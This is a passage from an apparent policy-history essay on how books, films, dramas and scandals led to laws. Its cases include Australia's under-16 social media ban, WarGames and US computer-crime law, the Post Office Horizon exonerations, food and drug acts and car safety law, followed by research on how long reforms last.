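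A week before the ban took effect, the communications minister opened the Australian Government's *Address National Press Club Canberra* by thanking News Corp, 36 Months and the parents who had campaigned. An election was due by early 2025, and Flew argues that Dutton's promise gave Albanese a further reason to act. Flew also says that Albanese and the state premiers agreed on some kind of national ban in May 2024. If so, the national plan was under way months before French finished his report.

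Public support was high from the start. Flew and his co-authors report in *Digital policy as problem space* that 61 percent of Australians backed a ban in August 2024 and 77 percent in November. The increase came after politicians had taken up the idea, so it can't explain why they did. They also reviewed submissions to the parliamentary inquiry. Companies wrote mostly about payments for journalism, while individuals wrote far more about age limits than about any other subject. This suggests genuine pressure from the public, although people who write to an inquiry may not be typical, and News Corp's campaign was running at the same time.

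Australia would probably have considered some restriction even without Haidt's book, because similar laws already existed abroad. France had legislated in 2023 to require parental consent for users under 15, and Florida's governor signed an age limit the day before the book was published. Judging by Malinauskas's testimony and the documents that follow it, the book probably led to a detailed draft sooner and gave the idea a determined sponsor. That may have decided whether Australia acted before its election. The book's contribution to the age limit and the national campaign is much less certain.

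The speed had drawbacks. The parliamentary inquiry did not recommend a ban, and more than 100 Australian academics had signed a letter opposing one. The public had little more than a day to comment on the bill but still sent over 15,000 submissions. An official review had also recommended a broader "digital duty of care," which would require companies to make their products safer for everyone, but the government put it off.

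### The dispute over Haidt's evidence

Haidt argues that childhood changed between about 2010 and 2015, when teenagers moved their social lives onto smartphones. He says this change caused the rise in depression and anxiety among adolescents, especially girls, that began in those years. He attributes the harm to lost sleep, less time with friends, fragmented attention and addiction. His evidence includes the timing of the rise in several countries, correlations between heavy use and depression, and experiments in which people cut back on social media.

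The psychologist Candice Odgers replied in a review for *Nature* that hundreds of researchers had looked for large effects and had mostly found either no effects or small and mixed ones. She thought troubled teenagers might use social media more, which would produce a correlation even if the platforms did no harm. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies had likewise concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescent health across the population.

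Part of the argument is about which correlation to use. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4 percent of the variation in teenagers' well-being. The share of variation is the square of the correlation, so this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. Haidt and his colleagues reply that this figure combines boys and girls, and very different activities, including watching television. For girls and social media alone, they found correlations of around 0.2, which would account for 4 percent of the variation. That is ten times as much, but it doesn't establish whether social media use affects girls' well-being or their well-being affects how much they use it.

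Haidt also objects that most experiments test the effect of individuals quitting social media rather than whole groups. If one girl quits Instagram while her friends stay, she may become lonelier, even if all of them would be happier without it. These experiments could therefore find no benefit from a policy that would help everyone. He adds that short experiments may measure withdrawal symptoms, and that his critics have no better explanation for why the decline began in several countries at once.

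The point about groups is reasonable, but it also means that existing experiments can't confirm his theory. The international timing is weaker evidence than he suggests, because changes in screening and in how doctors record mental illness affected some of the statistics, and adolescents' mental health did not worsen everywhere that smartphones spread. Social media plausibly harms some teenagers, particularly heavy users, but researchers have not established that it caused most of the rise. Politicians acted before researchers had settled the question. Flew thinks the book appealed to officials, despite academic criticism, partly because its language of addiction made sense to them.

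### Australia's first year

The ban took effect on December 10, 2025. Platforms must take "reasonable steps" to keep Australians under 16 from having accounts, and children and parents face no penalties. The eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares surveys of children aged 10 to 15 from just before the ban and about three months after it began.

| | Before | Three months after |
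|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who had used one in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who say most kids their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parents unaware that their child had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |
| Parents who support the restrictions | 68.6% | 68.1% |

Account ownership fell by about a fifth, but use barely fell, because children can watch videos without logging in or borrow someone else's account. Among those who still had an account, half said the platform hadn't asked them to confirm their age, and another 18 percent said it had estimated their age incorrectly. More than a third had listed their age as 16 or over. Children therefore rarely needed elaborate workarounds such as disguising their location.

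Most children reported little or no change in their well-being or offline activities. This isn't much evidence against Haidt, since most of them were still using the platforms. Fewer thought that "most kids" use social media, which may matter more to his theory because it depends on whole groups of friends leaving together. More parents didn't know about their child's use, which could be an early warning that some children are hiding it.

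The survey has no comparison group, and EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026) reports that the follow-up covered 803 children, who described their own behavior. Other data point the same way, however. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* describes a university study in which more than 85 percent of under-16s were still using restricted platforms.

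Enforcement has started slowly. In March 2026 the regulator said she was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. In June the government moved to double the A$49.5 million maximum fine, and the opposition and the Greens sent the bill to a committee. By October the maximum had reached A$109.2 million. That month the communications minister said the regulator was using her powers to "prepare her case" against the platforms (Stanciuc, 2026, *Social media ban*).

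The law also faces two challenges in Australia's High Court, which began hearing them on November 3, according to McGuirk (2026) in *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*. A rights group, the Digital Freedom Project, argues that the ban violates the freedom of political communication implied in Australia's constitution. The online forum Reddit raises similar concerns and says it shouldn't be grouped with the other platforms.

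### Adolescence and the spread of age limits

Other governments acted before Australia's results were known. By July 2026, Flew had counted five countries that had adopted comparable measures (Indonesia, Malaysia, Vietnam, China and Brazil) and at least 24 more considering them. The count combines different kinds of rules. Brazil, for example, lets under-16s keep accounts if they are linked to a parent's. Canada's government introduced a bill in June 2026 that would keep teenagers off platforms until the companies show that the platforms are safe.

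Britain took up the idea after the television drama *Adolescence*, which Netflix released in March 2025. The series follows a 13-year-old boy arrested for murdering a girl from his school, and explores how online misogyny may have influenced him. It drew more than 140 million views worldwide in three months. Prime Minister Keir Starmer watched it with his children, met its makers and supported showing it in schools.

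Several online safety rules took effect in Britain that year, including age checks for pornography in July. These rules implemented the Online Safety Act of 2023 on a schedule the regulator had set before the series appeared. Starmer did not respond to the series with a social media ban. According to Flew, he was initially reluctant and changed course after sustained pressure from the Conservative opposition, two votes for a ban in the House of Lords and support from senior figures in his own party.

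A public consultation in the spring of 2026 drew over 116,000 responses. Ninety percent of the parents of 10- to 15-year-olds who took part supported restricting access for under-16s, compared with 19 percent of the children. Respondents chose to take part, so these figures can't be generalized to all parents or children. The government then proposed an "Australia-plus" ban. The series may have helped by making the subject a national preoccupation a year earlier, but the ban was modeled on Australia's, and much of the pressure for it came from the opposition.

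### Why some of these moments led to laws

Audience size is a poor guide to these outcomes. *The Social Dilemma* and *Adolescence* had very large audiences, but neither is clearly linked to a specific law. As far as the records show, the most influential reader of *The Anxious Generation* was one woman in Adelaide whose husband had the power to commission a draft law.

The best evidence comes from places that responded differently to the same revelation. Cambridge Analytica was at least as big a story in Washington as in Sacramento, but only California had an initiative heading for the ballot. Haugen gave similar evidence to legislators in Washington, London and Brussels within about five weeks, but only the two European legislatures had government-backed bills in progress. Publicity was roughly the same in each comparison, so it can't explain the different responses.

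A draft did not always have to be ready beforehand. French started his after *The Anxious Generation* appeared and finished it in about four months. The House could still stop the Kids Online Safety Act by doing nothing, even though the bill was already drafted and had committed sponsors and the support of almost the whole Senate.

Legislators found it much harder to do nothing when they faced a deadline. If Congress had ignored the NSA's phone program in 2015, the legal power behind it would have stayed expired. Companies in California would have faced a stricter initiative if the legislature had not acted by June 28. The European Parliament wanted to vote on the GDPR before its elections in May 2014, and Albanese had promised a law by the end of the year. Congress had no such deadline for privacy or child safety, and while it delayed, the existing rules for companies stayed in place.

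A deadline is on record before anyone knows the outcome, so this explanation is easier to test than one based on an open policy window. But these are a few famous cases, and some don't fit. Britain's Online Safety Act and the EU's Digital Services Act passed without a comparable deadline because British governments and the European Commission kept pushing them.

Publicity still affected what opponents were willing to do. Facebook stopped supporting the campaign against California's initiative, and conservative members of the European Parliament abandoned positions they had shared with the technology companies. In both places, people were already pushing for stricter rules when the story broke, and the scandal made it harder to oppose them.

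## Computers, cars, food and drugs: cases where law followed quickly

Australia banned under-16s from social media eight months after *The Anxious Generation* came out. Several older laws followed a film, book or scandal about as quickly, and people often cite them as proof that a single work can produce a law. In nearly all these cases someone had already been campaigning for years, so the best clue to what the film, book or scandal contributed is how the final law differed from earlier proposals.

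### *WarGames*

In *WarGames*, which opened on June 3, 1983, a teenager with a home computer breaks into the system that controls America's nuclear missiles, thinking it is a game, and nearly starts a world war. President Reagan watched the film at Camp David that weekend. On June 8, according to MEL Magazine, he described the plot to cabinet members and congressmen, then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether this could really happen. A week later, Vessey told him "the problem is much worse than you think," as quoted in *WarGames and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (2016).

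In September 1984 Reagan issued a directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984). The journalist Kaplan (2016) identifies Donald Latham, the Pentagon official whom Vessey had assigned to answer Reagan's question, as its main author. Few media moments have such a short, well-documented path to an official decision. But Latham was a former analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), and the directive gave that agency the leading role in securing computers, so he may have wanted something like it before Reagan asked.

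Officials already knew of the problem before *WarGames*. President Carter's 1977 directive covered the protection of telecommunications, and the 1984 text gives the merging of telephone and computer systems as one reason for a broader policy, a reason unrelated to the film. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had warned since 1967 that outsiders could get into computers that had remote users. The screenwriters consulted him, so the film drew on the experts' concern, much as *The China Syndrome* drew on the antinuclear movement. The film probably got the president's attention sooner than another memo would have.

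The directive's central arrangement lasted a little over three years. Representative Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, objected to giving such a role to the NSA, which the law barred from spying on Americans, and Kaplan recounts how Brooks sponsored a law to override the directive. Congress passed the Computer Security Act in December 1987, putting the civilian National Bureau of Standards in charge of security standards for most of the government's unclassified computers. The NSA kept responsibility for classified and many military systems.

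#### The computer crime law

The legislative record suggests that people other than Reagan led the push for the first federal computer crime law, although Throwbacks, an entertainment site, credits him with leading it after he saw *WarGames*. Senator Abraham Ribicoff, who had held the pesticide hearings of 1963, introduced a computer crime bill in 1977, and Florida passed a state law the next year. In the summer of 1983, the press reported that a group of young men from Milwaukee, the 414s, had broken into dozens of computers, including one belonging to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Like the accident at Three Mile Island, the break-ins made a film's story look real soon after its release. *Attacks on computers*, the laboratory's later summary of the congressional response, counts six House bills on computer crime that year and several days of hearings on the 414s and others.

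The House Subcommittee on Crime's *Counterfeit Access Device and Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (1985) collects hearings that began in September 1983 and continued the following March. By April 1984 the administration was trying to catch up. In a White House memo, *Computer Crime Legislation* (1984), John Roberts, later chief justice of the United States, reported that the Justice Department wanted quick clearance for its own bill because Representative William Hughes would otherwise go ahead with his on April 26. The House passed a bill by Hughes in July, and parts of it became law in October as a section of a large crime package.

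Members of Congress watched a clip of the film at a hearing, and a 1984 House report called it "a realistic representation of the automatic dialing" that home computers could do. This is better evidence of influence than a passing mention in a speech, since the committee used the film to explain the technology. But the committee could have used the 414s, a real group of hackers, for the same purpose.

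The law also took little from the film's message. The danger in *WarGames* comes largely from a military that has handed its launch decisions to a machine. Congress criminalized what the boy did but did not restrict the machine. According to the encyclopedia entry *Counterfeit Access Device and Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984*, the first version covered only three kinds of conduct, which were, broadly, obtaining national security secrets, obtaining financial records and interfering with government computers. The Justice Department's draft dealt with people who used computers to defraud or embezzle. Dishonest employees were a far greater risk than outside hackers, though hackers got most of the publicity.

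Congress then expanded the law well beyond anything in the film. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986* (1986) accompanied a bill that added offenses such as computer fraud and trafficking in passwords. Ten years later, Congress passed further amendments recommended by the committee, which extended the law to practically any computer connected to the internet. Prosecutors began using the law against people who had permission to use a computer but broke the rules for its use.

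In 2021 the Supreme Court ended much of that. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had searched a license plate database for money. The court ruled 6–3 that he had not broken this law, because he was entitled to use the database and his purpose did not matter. The next year the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people who probe computers in good faith to find security flaws.

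By the time Congress acted, it had been considering computer crime for about a decade, states were legislating, and the 414s had embarrassed a nuclear weapons laboratory. Congress would probably have passed some law by the mid-1980s without *WarGames*. There is a stronger case that the film led to the directive, which Congress soon undid.

### *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*

A British television drama had a larger effect. It covered a problem that journalists had been reporting for almost fifteen years. In 1999 the Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. Subpostmasters ran many of these branches as independent businesses and had to cover any losses. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office often prosecuted the subpostmaster for theft, fraud or false accounting. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* reports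 more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015.

*Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven subpostmasters in May 2009, and the BBC program *Panorama* investigated in 2015. More than 500 subpostmasters sued. In December 2019, a High Court judge concluded that software errors in Horizon could have caused shortfalls, according to *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, published on Bentham's Gaze. Courts began overturning convictions, and the government set up a public inquiry.

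Over the first four days of January 2024, ITV broadcast *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, a drama about Alan Bates, the former subpostmaster who led the campaign. On January 10 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak promised a law to exonerate those convicted, and it received royal assent on May 24. The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act quashed whole categories of convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland at once, without requiring anyone to appeal. Scotland passed its own version soon afterward.

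The case allows a before-and-after comparison, because the central facts had been public since at least the 2019 judgment. A minister told the Business and Trade Committee's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (2026) hearing that the courts had overturned over 100 convictions before Parliament acted, which is roughly 23 a year after the judgment. The committee's chair said 611 people had had convictions quashed under the new law. At the earlier pace, the courts would have needed about another quarter of a century to clear as many. They might have sped up, but many subpostmasters had never appealed, and some had died.

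Other pressures explain part of the change. The inquiry was hearing damaging evidence, and an election was due within a year. In December 2023, before the broadcast, the government's own advisory board on compensation had urged ministers to overturn all the convictions. Hardly anyone was defending the convictions, and the main objection was the constitutional one that Parliament should not overrule courts. Without the broadcast, ministers might have acted on the board's advice eventually, but it is hard to believe they would have promised a law within ten days.

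Carrying out the law has taken a lot of work since then. Officials have to trace people through old records, and by January 2026 only 450 of the 611 had received full payment. Twenty-nine people officials had first judged ineligible turned out to qualify. Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, had paid nothing toward compensation of about £1.8 billion, although it accepted that it should contribute.

Parliament also left out people convicted on evidence from Capture, the accounting software that some branches used before Horizon. The minister said the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, was assessing 35 such cases and that courts had not yet overturned any. When the chair asked what would change her mind, she answered, "Numbers or more evidence." Capture had far fewer victims than Horizon, no favorable court rulings and no drama about it, so we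 can't tell from the comparison how much the drama mattered. But the minister's answer suggests that court victories before 2024 gave ministers a justification that a television program could not.

#### The presumption that computers work

Horizon evidence was persuasive in court partly because criminal courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Prosecutors could present Horizon's figures without proving that the system was reliable. Subpostmasters had to produce evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error records. Most defendants had no way to get those records or didn't know what to ask for.

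Until 2000, prosecutors had to show that a computer had been operating properly before they could rely on its output. Parliament passed the repeal of that requirement in 1999 after the Law Commission, an official body that reviews the law, advised that it was unnecessary. The Post Office had also argued for the repeal, according to Solicitors Journal.

Ministers refused to alter the presumption in the same spring that Parliament exonerated the subpostmasters. On April 24, 2024, one month before the exoneration law received royal assent, a government spokesman objected that almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent, so a change could impede prosecutors. The reply appears in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*. Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords, disagreed, arguing that the widespread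 use of computer evidence makes it more important that courts can question it.

The next UK government seemed more willing to act. In January 2025 it asked for expert views in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), and accepted in its press release, *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, that Horizon had proved the presumption flawed. A year later there was still no bill on the subject, so members of the House of Lords tried to amend the Victims and Courts Bill. The first version of their amendment, in February 2026, would have restored the old duty to prove that the computer worked (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

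The second version, debated in March, was milder. It would have abolished the presumption but let courts admit computer evidence that nobody challenged, or that nobody could reasonably challenge. A judge would have needed to be satisfied that the evidence was reliable only in disputed cases. Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime supporter of the subpostmasters, said that France, Germany and India had stricter rules and that their criminal courts still functioned. But he understood from a meeting that the minister preferred to use court rules, and the sponsor withdrew the amendment. Arbuthnot said that using court rules would leave in place the "absurdity" of presuming computer evidence reliable. Kidron warned in the same debate that deepfakes and AI errors made the presumption even harder to defend.

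The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, discussed the subject on May 1. Its minutes, *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026), record concern about the potentially severe consequences of having to prove in every case that a computer worked. That is a good objection to the February amendment but a poor one to the March amendment, which required proof only in disputed cases. The committee approved draft changes about hearsay and direct evidence from computers, and sent them to ministers for consultation with the Lords who had spoken in the debate. Its next set of rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, made on June 29, left the part on hearsay unchanged. Two and a half years after the drama, Parliament still had not removed the presumption, though it had cleared the people whom the presumption helped convict.

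### Food and drugs

Upton Sinclair wrote *The Jungle*, a novel about immigrants in Chicago's meatpacking plants, to win sympathy for workers and converts to socialism. Readers were more upset by its descriptions of rotten and contaminated meat. Sinclair said he had aimed for the public's heart, but "by accident I hit it in the stomach." Doubleday published the book in late February 1906, and President Theodore Roosevelt signed the Pure Food and Drug Act and the Meat Inspection Act on June 30.

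Members of Congress introduced about 100 food and drug bills between 1879 and 1906, and Harvey Wiley, the chief chemist at the Department of Agriculture, had campaigned for a law since the 1880s. The Senate passed the pure food bill on February 21, 1906, five days before *The Jungle* came out. A socialist newspaper had serialized the novel in 1905, so it could have had some earlier influence, but its publication as a book can't explain the Senate vote. The book may well have helped in the House, where the bill had often stalled.

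The meat law is more closely connected to the novel. After reading it, Roosevelt sent two investigators to Chicago, and they confirmed many of its descriptions of filth. Senator Albert Beveridge drafted a new inspection bill that May. Federal inspectors had checked some meat since the early 1890s, mainly to satisfy foreign buyers. With European sales falling, the largest packers could see the value of a government stamp, so they fought over the bill's details rather than inspection itself. They got Congress to pay for the inspections and to drop a requirement to date canned meat. Neither law improved conditions for the meatpacking workers.

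Congress began considering a reform of the 1906 drug law in 1933, but makers of patent medicines opposed it, as did many newspapers that carried their advertising. A best seller of that year, *100,000,000 Guinea Pigs*, accused companies of testing dangerous foods, drugs and cosmetics on the public. The bill still stalled for more than four years. In the fall of 1937, the Massengill Company sold a liquid form of the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide without testing it for toxicity. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and more than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product only because the company called it an "elixir," which implied that it contained alcohol.

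President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938. Most of it came from the stalled reform bill. The most important addition required companies to submit evidence of a new drug's safety to the FDA before selling it. Massengill had sold its drug without such evidence, so the deaths changed the law's contents as well as helping it pass. A book and a disaster publicized overlapping problems in the same decade, but only the disaster quickly broke the deadlock, as Birkland's theory of focusing events would predict.

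That safety review later kept thalidomide off the American market. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the FDA, repeatedly asked for better evidence. Doctors in Europe and elsewhere prescribed the drug as a sedative and for morning sickness, and about 10,000 children were born with severe defects. *The Washington Post* told Kelsey's story on July 15, 1962, and on October 10 President Kennedy signed amendments that greatly strengthened the FDA.

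The bill behind those amendments began as an effort to lower drug prices. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, but in June 1962 his colleagues removed much of his bill. His staff tipped off the *Post*'s reporter about Kelsey, the kind of cooperation between journalists and government staff that Cook, Tyler and colleagues found in their experiment. The revived bill required companies to prove that new drugs were effective, and the FDA to approve each one before sale. Thalidomide, however, was an effective sedative, and its problem was safety, which existing law already allowed the FDA to consider. Kefauver's proposals on patents and prices, which the scandal did nothing to support, were dropped.

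### Ralph Nader and General Motors

Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* came out in November 1965. Nader, then a little-known lawyer, argued that carmakers blamed drivers for deaths that better design could prevent. His first chapter attacked the Chevrolet Corvair, a General Motors car that he said could easily go out of control. In March 1966 the company admitted that it had hired private detectives to investigate him. They had questioned his friends about his private life, and Nader said that women had tried to lure him into compromising situations. The company's president apologized at a Senate hearing on March 22, and Congress passed a car safety law that summer with no votes against it.

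Ribicoff again chaired the hearing. He had started investigating car safety in 1965, months before the book came out, and Nader had advised his staff. Congress had already required safety features in cars that the federal government bought. President Lyndon Johnson sent Congress a bill on March 2, a week before General Motors' admission, so the scandal did not put the issue on the agenda.

The scandal probably made the law stronger. Johnson's bill would have let the government set safety standards if the industry's efforts fell short, while the final law required it to set them. Carmakers had lost much of their credibility by then, although supporters in Congress had wanted a tougher bill from the start. Nader also wanted criminal penalties for companies that knowingly broke the rules, but Congress refused. The law covered every new car, so it didn't depend on his case against the Corvair.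 A government study concluded in 1972 that the Corvair handled no worse than comparable cars.

### How the cases compare

The table measures time from a work's release, or from the event or news story that started the surge of attention, to the signing of the law.

| Moment and law | Time | Prepared proposal | Identifiable victims | Organized opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *WarGames*; computer crime | 16 months | Federal bills since 1977 | None in reality; the 414s' targets soon supplied some | Little |
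| *Mr Bates*; exoneration | Under 5 months | Advisory board's proposal | Hundreds of subpostmasters | Little |
| *The Jungle*; food and meat | 4 months | Food bills since 1879; new meat bill | Mostly anonymous consumers | Strong, but large packers had reasons to accept inspection |
| Sulfanilamide; drug safety | 8 months | Reform bill since 1933 | More than 100 dead | Strong before the deaths |
| Thalidomide; drug effectiveness | Under 3 months | Kefauver's weakened bill | Thousands of children, mostly abroad | Strong before the news story |
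| *Unsafe at Any Speed*; car safety | 9 months | Hearings since 1965; Johnson's bill | Crash victims, and Nader himself | Strong before the apology |

These laws look less sudden when we count from the first serious proposal. By that measure, food reform took 27 years, the computer crime law seven and the 1938 drug law five. In all six cases a campaign or proposal was already under way, which fits Kingdon's account of policy windows. Opponents were divided, newly embarrassed or weak from the start. Identifiable victims seem less essential, since the computer crime law and the food laws passed with few victims the public could name.

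These cases are famous because a law followed, so they can't show how often the same conditions lead to nothing. The failures within them are more useful for this purpose. *100,000,000 Guinea Pigs* had a large readership and a bill ready to pass, but an industry was united against the bill. The failure to change the presumption about computers is more surprising, because reformers had a draft, well-known victims and an unusually effective television drama, and no industry openly campaigned against them. The exoneration law may have succeeded where this reform failed because it reopened only a limited number of old convictions, whereas ministers feared that changing the presumption could slow down almost every criminal trial.

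## How long the changes lasted

The effects of a media moment on public attention, public opinion, the text of the law and its enforcement can fade at different speeds. The extra Twitter posts in King and colleagues' experiments stopped within a week, while American support for nuclear power took years to fall and recover. A statute normally stays in force until a legislature or a court changes it, even if the public loses interest. Enforcement depends on money and staff, so it can weaken while the statute stays the same. A claim that a reform lasted is therefore unclear unless it specifies which of these effects lasted.

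### Do agencies outlast the attention that created them?

Downs thought that agencies founded during a surge of enthusiasm almost always survive it. Peters and Hogwood's *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested parts of his theory by counting changes in the organization of the US federal government from March 1933 to July 1982. It found 2,071 changes of three kinds. An initiation created a new organization, a succession replaced an existing one with another that did similar work, and a termination abolished one without replacing it. The paper sorted the changes by decade and policy area.

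Organizational change had a clear peak decade in almost every area. For 12 areas, Peters and Hogwood could compare that peak with the peak in public concern, using 79 Gallup polls that asked about the country's most important problem. Organizational change peaked in the same decade as concern in seven areas, a decade later in four, and a decade earlier in welfare. This suggests that governments respond to public concern, although where both peaked in the same decade, the reorganization could have come first.

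Activity also stayed higher after the peak, averaging 66 percent more in five areas after the peak decade than before it. This figure is less reliable than it looks because it leaves out housing, which peaked in the 1940s and was no busier afterward than before. Housing had 17 percent of its events in the 1930s and an average of 16 percent in each of the three decades after the peak. The figure also includes education, whose busiest decade in the same data was the 1970s, the last in the study, so the data cover no decade after its peak.

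Many new organizations did not keep their original form. A third of the changes in agriculture in the 1930s were initiations, but 82 percent of those in the 1940s were successions. Peters and Hogwood suggest that governments that create many organizations quickly make mistakes they have to correct later.

The environment, the subject of Downs's original article, fits his prediction less well. Peters and Hogwood counted 33 events there, including 15 initiations and seven successions. The other 11 must have been terminations, all between 1970 and 1982. The count gives a small office the same weight as a major agency. It also doesn't track individual organizations, so it can't show what share of those founded at a peak outlived it.

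### How often programs end and laws change

The political scientists Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell estimated how likely a federal program is to end or change. Eric Patashnik, who studies what happens to reforms after they pass, summarized their results in an interview with the Niskanen Center. In each of its first ten years, a program has a 4 to 5 percent chance of ending or changing substantially, including a 1 percent chance of ending outright. About 15 percent of programs end within 20 years.

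Small annual risks add up. If the risk is h every year, the share of programs that remain after t years is

(1 − h)^t

If programs have a 1 percent chance of ending each year, about 10 percent end within a decade. Between 34 and 40 percent end or change substantially in that time if the annual chance of either is 4 to 5 percent. At a constant 1 percent risk, 18 percent of programs would end within 20 years, so the lower figure of 15 percent implies that the annual risk falls to roughly 0.6 percent in the second decade.

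These estimates apply to spending programs, which end if Congress stops funding them. A regulation stays in force until someone removes it, so it probably lasts longer than a spending program, though its enforcement may not.

Jordan Ragusa found a similar pattern in statutes. His research, described in LegBranch's *The Likelihood of "Repealing Health Care"* (2010), tracked when Congress formally repealed any provisions of landmark American laws passed from 1951 to 2006. A law's risk of repeal rose for about ten years and then declined. One likely reason for the rise is that the politicians who passed the law gradually lose their seats. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?*, which reports later work, finds that repeals become more likely as this happens. Meanwhile, the law gains supporters who would lose from its repeal, and they may eventually outweigh its opponents.

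Ragusa's measure counts a law as partly repealed even if it loses just one provision out of hundreds. Complete reversals are much rarer. *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization* identifies 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, or about two every three years.

When both parties help to write a law, Congress may be more likely to amend it but less likely to repeal it. *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan, 2008) found that Congress was more likely to amend major laws written by diverse coalitions, for instance when different parties controlled parts of the government. Ragusa found that laws passed under divided government were less likely to be repealed, once he followed them for long enough. These findings can both be true, because two parties may keep adjusting a law that neither wants to abolish. An amendment isn't always a sign of decay,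 since it can also strengthen a law, as happened with the computer crime law of 1984.

Support from both parties could help laws that follow scandals last longer. In the Niskanen Center interview, Patashnik cites a finding by Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead that a law supported by the whole majority party and nobody else is at greater risk than one supported by half of each party. Culpepper and colleagues expect corporate scandals to unite the parties. The American car safety law and California's privacy law both passed without opposition.

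None of these studies compares laws that followed media moments with otherwise similar laws that did not, so we don't know whether publicity makes a law more or less durable. A good comparison would match laws by subject, length and age, and track repeal and enforcement for well over a decade. Researchers would also have to decide whether to match laws by the size of the majority that passed them. Without that match, they might credit publicity with durability that came from broad support. But if publicity had created that support, matching would hide part of its effect.

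### What keeps a reform in place

In *Reforms at Risk*, Patashnik examined reforms in six areas of American policy, including taxes, airline deregulation and emissions trading. *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008) describes them as made for the general public without the backing of powerful interest groups. Most rules that follow a media moment are also made for the general public and lack such backing. Patashnik concluded that lasting reforms destroy the existing arrangement of agencies and interests and change the surrounding politics.

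Two of his cases illustrate the difference. Patashnik and Zelizer, in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, explain that when Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it also scheduled the abolition of the board that had protected them from competition. Airlines that wanted the protection back no longer had an agency to ask. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 closed many loopholes but left the procedures for passing tax bills unchanged, so lobbyists could immediately ask for new ones. President George H. W. Bush pushed for some, although he had been vice president when the reform passed.

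Unlike abolition, new rules usually need a permanent agency whose staff keep working after everyone else loses interest. The Civilian Conservation Corps, which Congress created in 1933 to give unemployed young people work, had only temporary administration and funding. It did not survive the Second World War, when the military and arms factories needed the same people. But permanence isn't enough. Around 1970 the federal housing department failed to end residential segregation, partly because it wasn't independent enough to withstand a political backlash.

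Companies that have paid to comply with a law can also help it last. Suppose an age-checking system costs a platform $10 million to build and $1 million a year to run. Before the platform builds it, repealing the law would save both costs. Afterward, repeal would save only the running costs, and might help a competitor that never built a system. The firms that sell age checks would also want the law to stay. But a platform that expects a quick repeal has reason to delay building anything, which makes repeal easier. Patashnik and Zelizer suggest that passing a law by a narrow margin can create doubt about whether it will last.

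Beneficiaries protect a policy best when they are numerous, organized and aware of what they receive. Social Security, the American pension program, helped make retired people the country's most politically active age group. Its start was uncertain because the original law began collecting taxes in 1937 but set regular pensions to begin in 1942. Congress later moved the first payments up to 1940.

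Regulation rarely creates a group like this. People who avoid an illness because of a pesticide rule will never know it, so they have no reason to defend the rule. Even people who benefit directly from a law may turn against it if they misunderstand its cost. In 1988 Congress added drug coverage to Medicare, the health program for older Americans, and charged the richest of them up to $800 extra. Opponents falsely claimed that everyone would pay the maximum. Congress repealed the law about a year later, even though it had passed overwhelmingly.

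A reform may also be better protected if outsiders can sue to enforce it or if other countries adopt it, though the statistical studies of repeal and termination don't test either. Outsiders can use the courts to demand enforcement when an agency has lost interest, as environmental groups did over DDT and chlorpyrifos. Companies can go to court too, so this protection depends on who wins. When other countries adopt a reform, a global company gains less from repeal in one country because it would still have to comply elsewhere. Britain's proposal to follow Australia on age limits could have that effect if the two sets of rules are similar enough for companies to use one system for both.

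### How reforms weaken

Repealing a law is difficult and conspicuous, so opponents often prefer quieter methods, such as cutting the regulator's budget. If a regulator loses half its inspectors, companies can expect about half as many inspections under the same law. Such a cut will rarely attract as much attention as the original scandal did.

Weak rulemaking can have the same result. Most statutes use general language that an agency has to turn into detailed requirements, and interest groups can influence those details with little public attention. Patashnik says groups that lose a fight over an environmental law often weaken it later through lobbying and the courts.

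Some provisions never take effect. Scheffler (2024) shows that Congress and the courts removed or scaled back several of the most consequential parts of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, some before they took effect. He attributes this partly to tradeoffs between passing the law and making it last. A legislature rushing to respond to a scandal may face the same tradeoff, for example if it delays a rule's start date to win the last few votes.

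Courts can change a law without any action by the legislature. Maltzman, Mark and colleagues argue in *Stepping on Congress* (2022) that a law's effect often depends on whether judges interpret its provisions and how they reconcile them with other laws. Courts can also correct a law's excesses, as the Supreme Court did when it narrowed the computer crime law in 2021.

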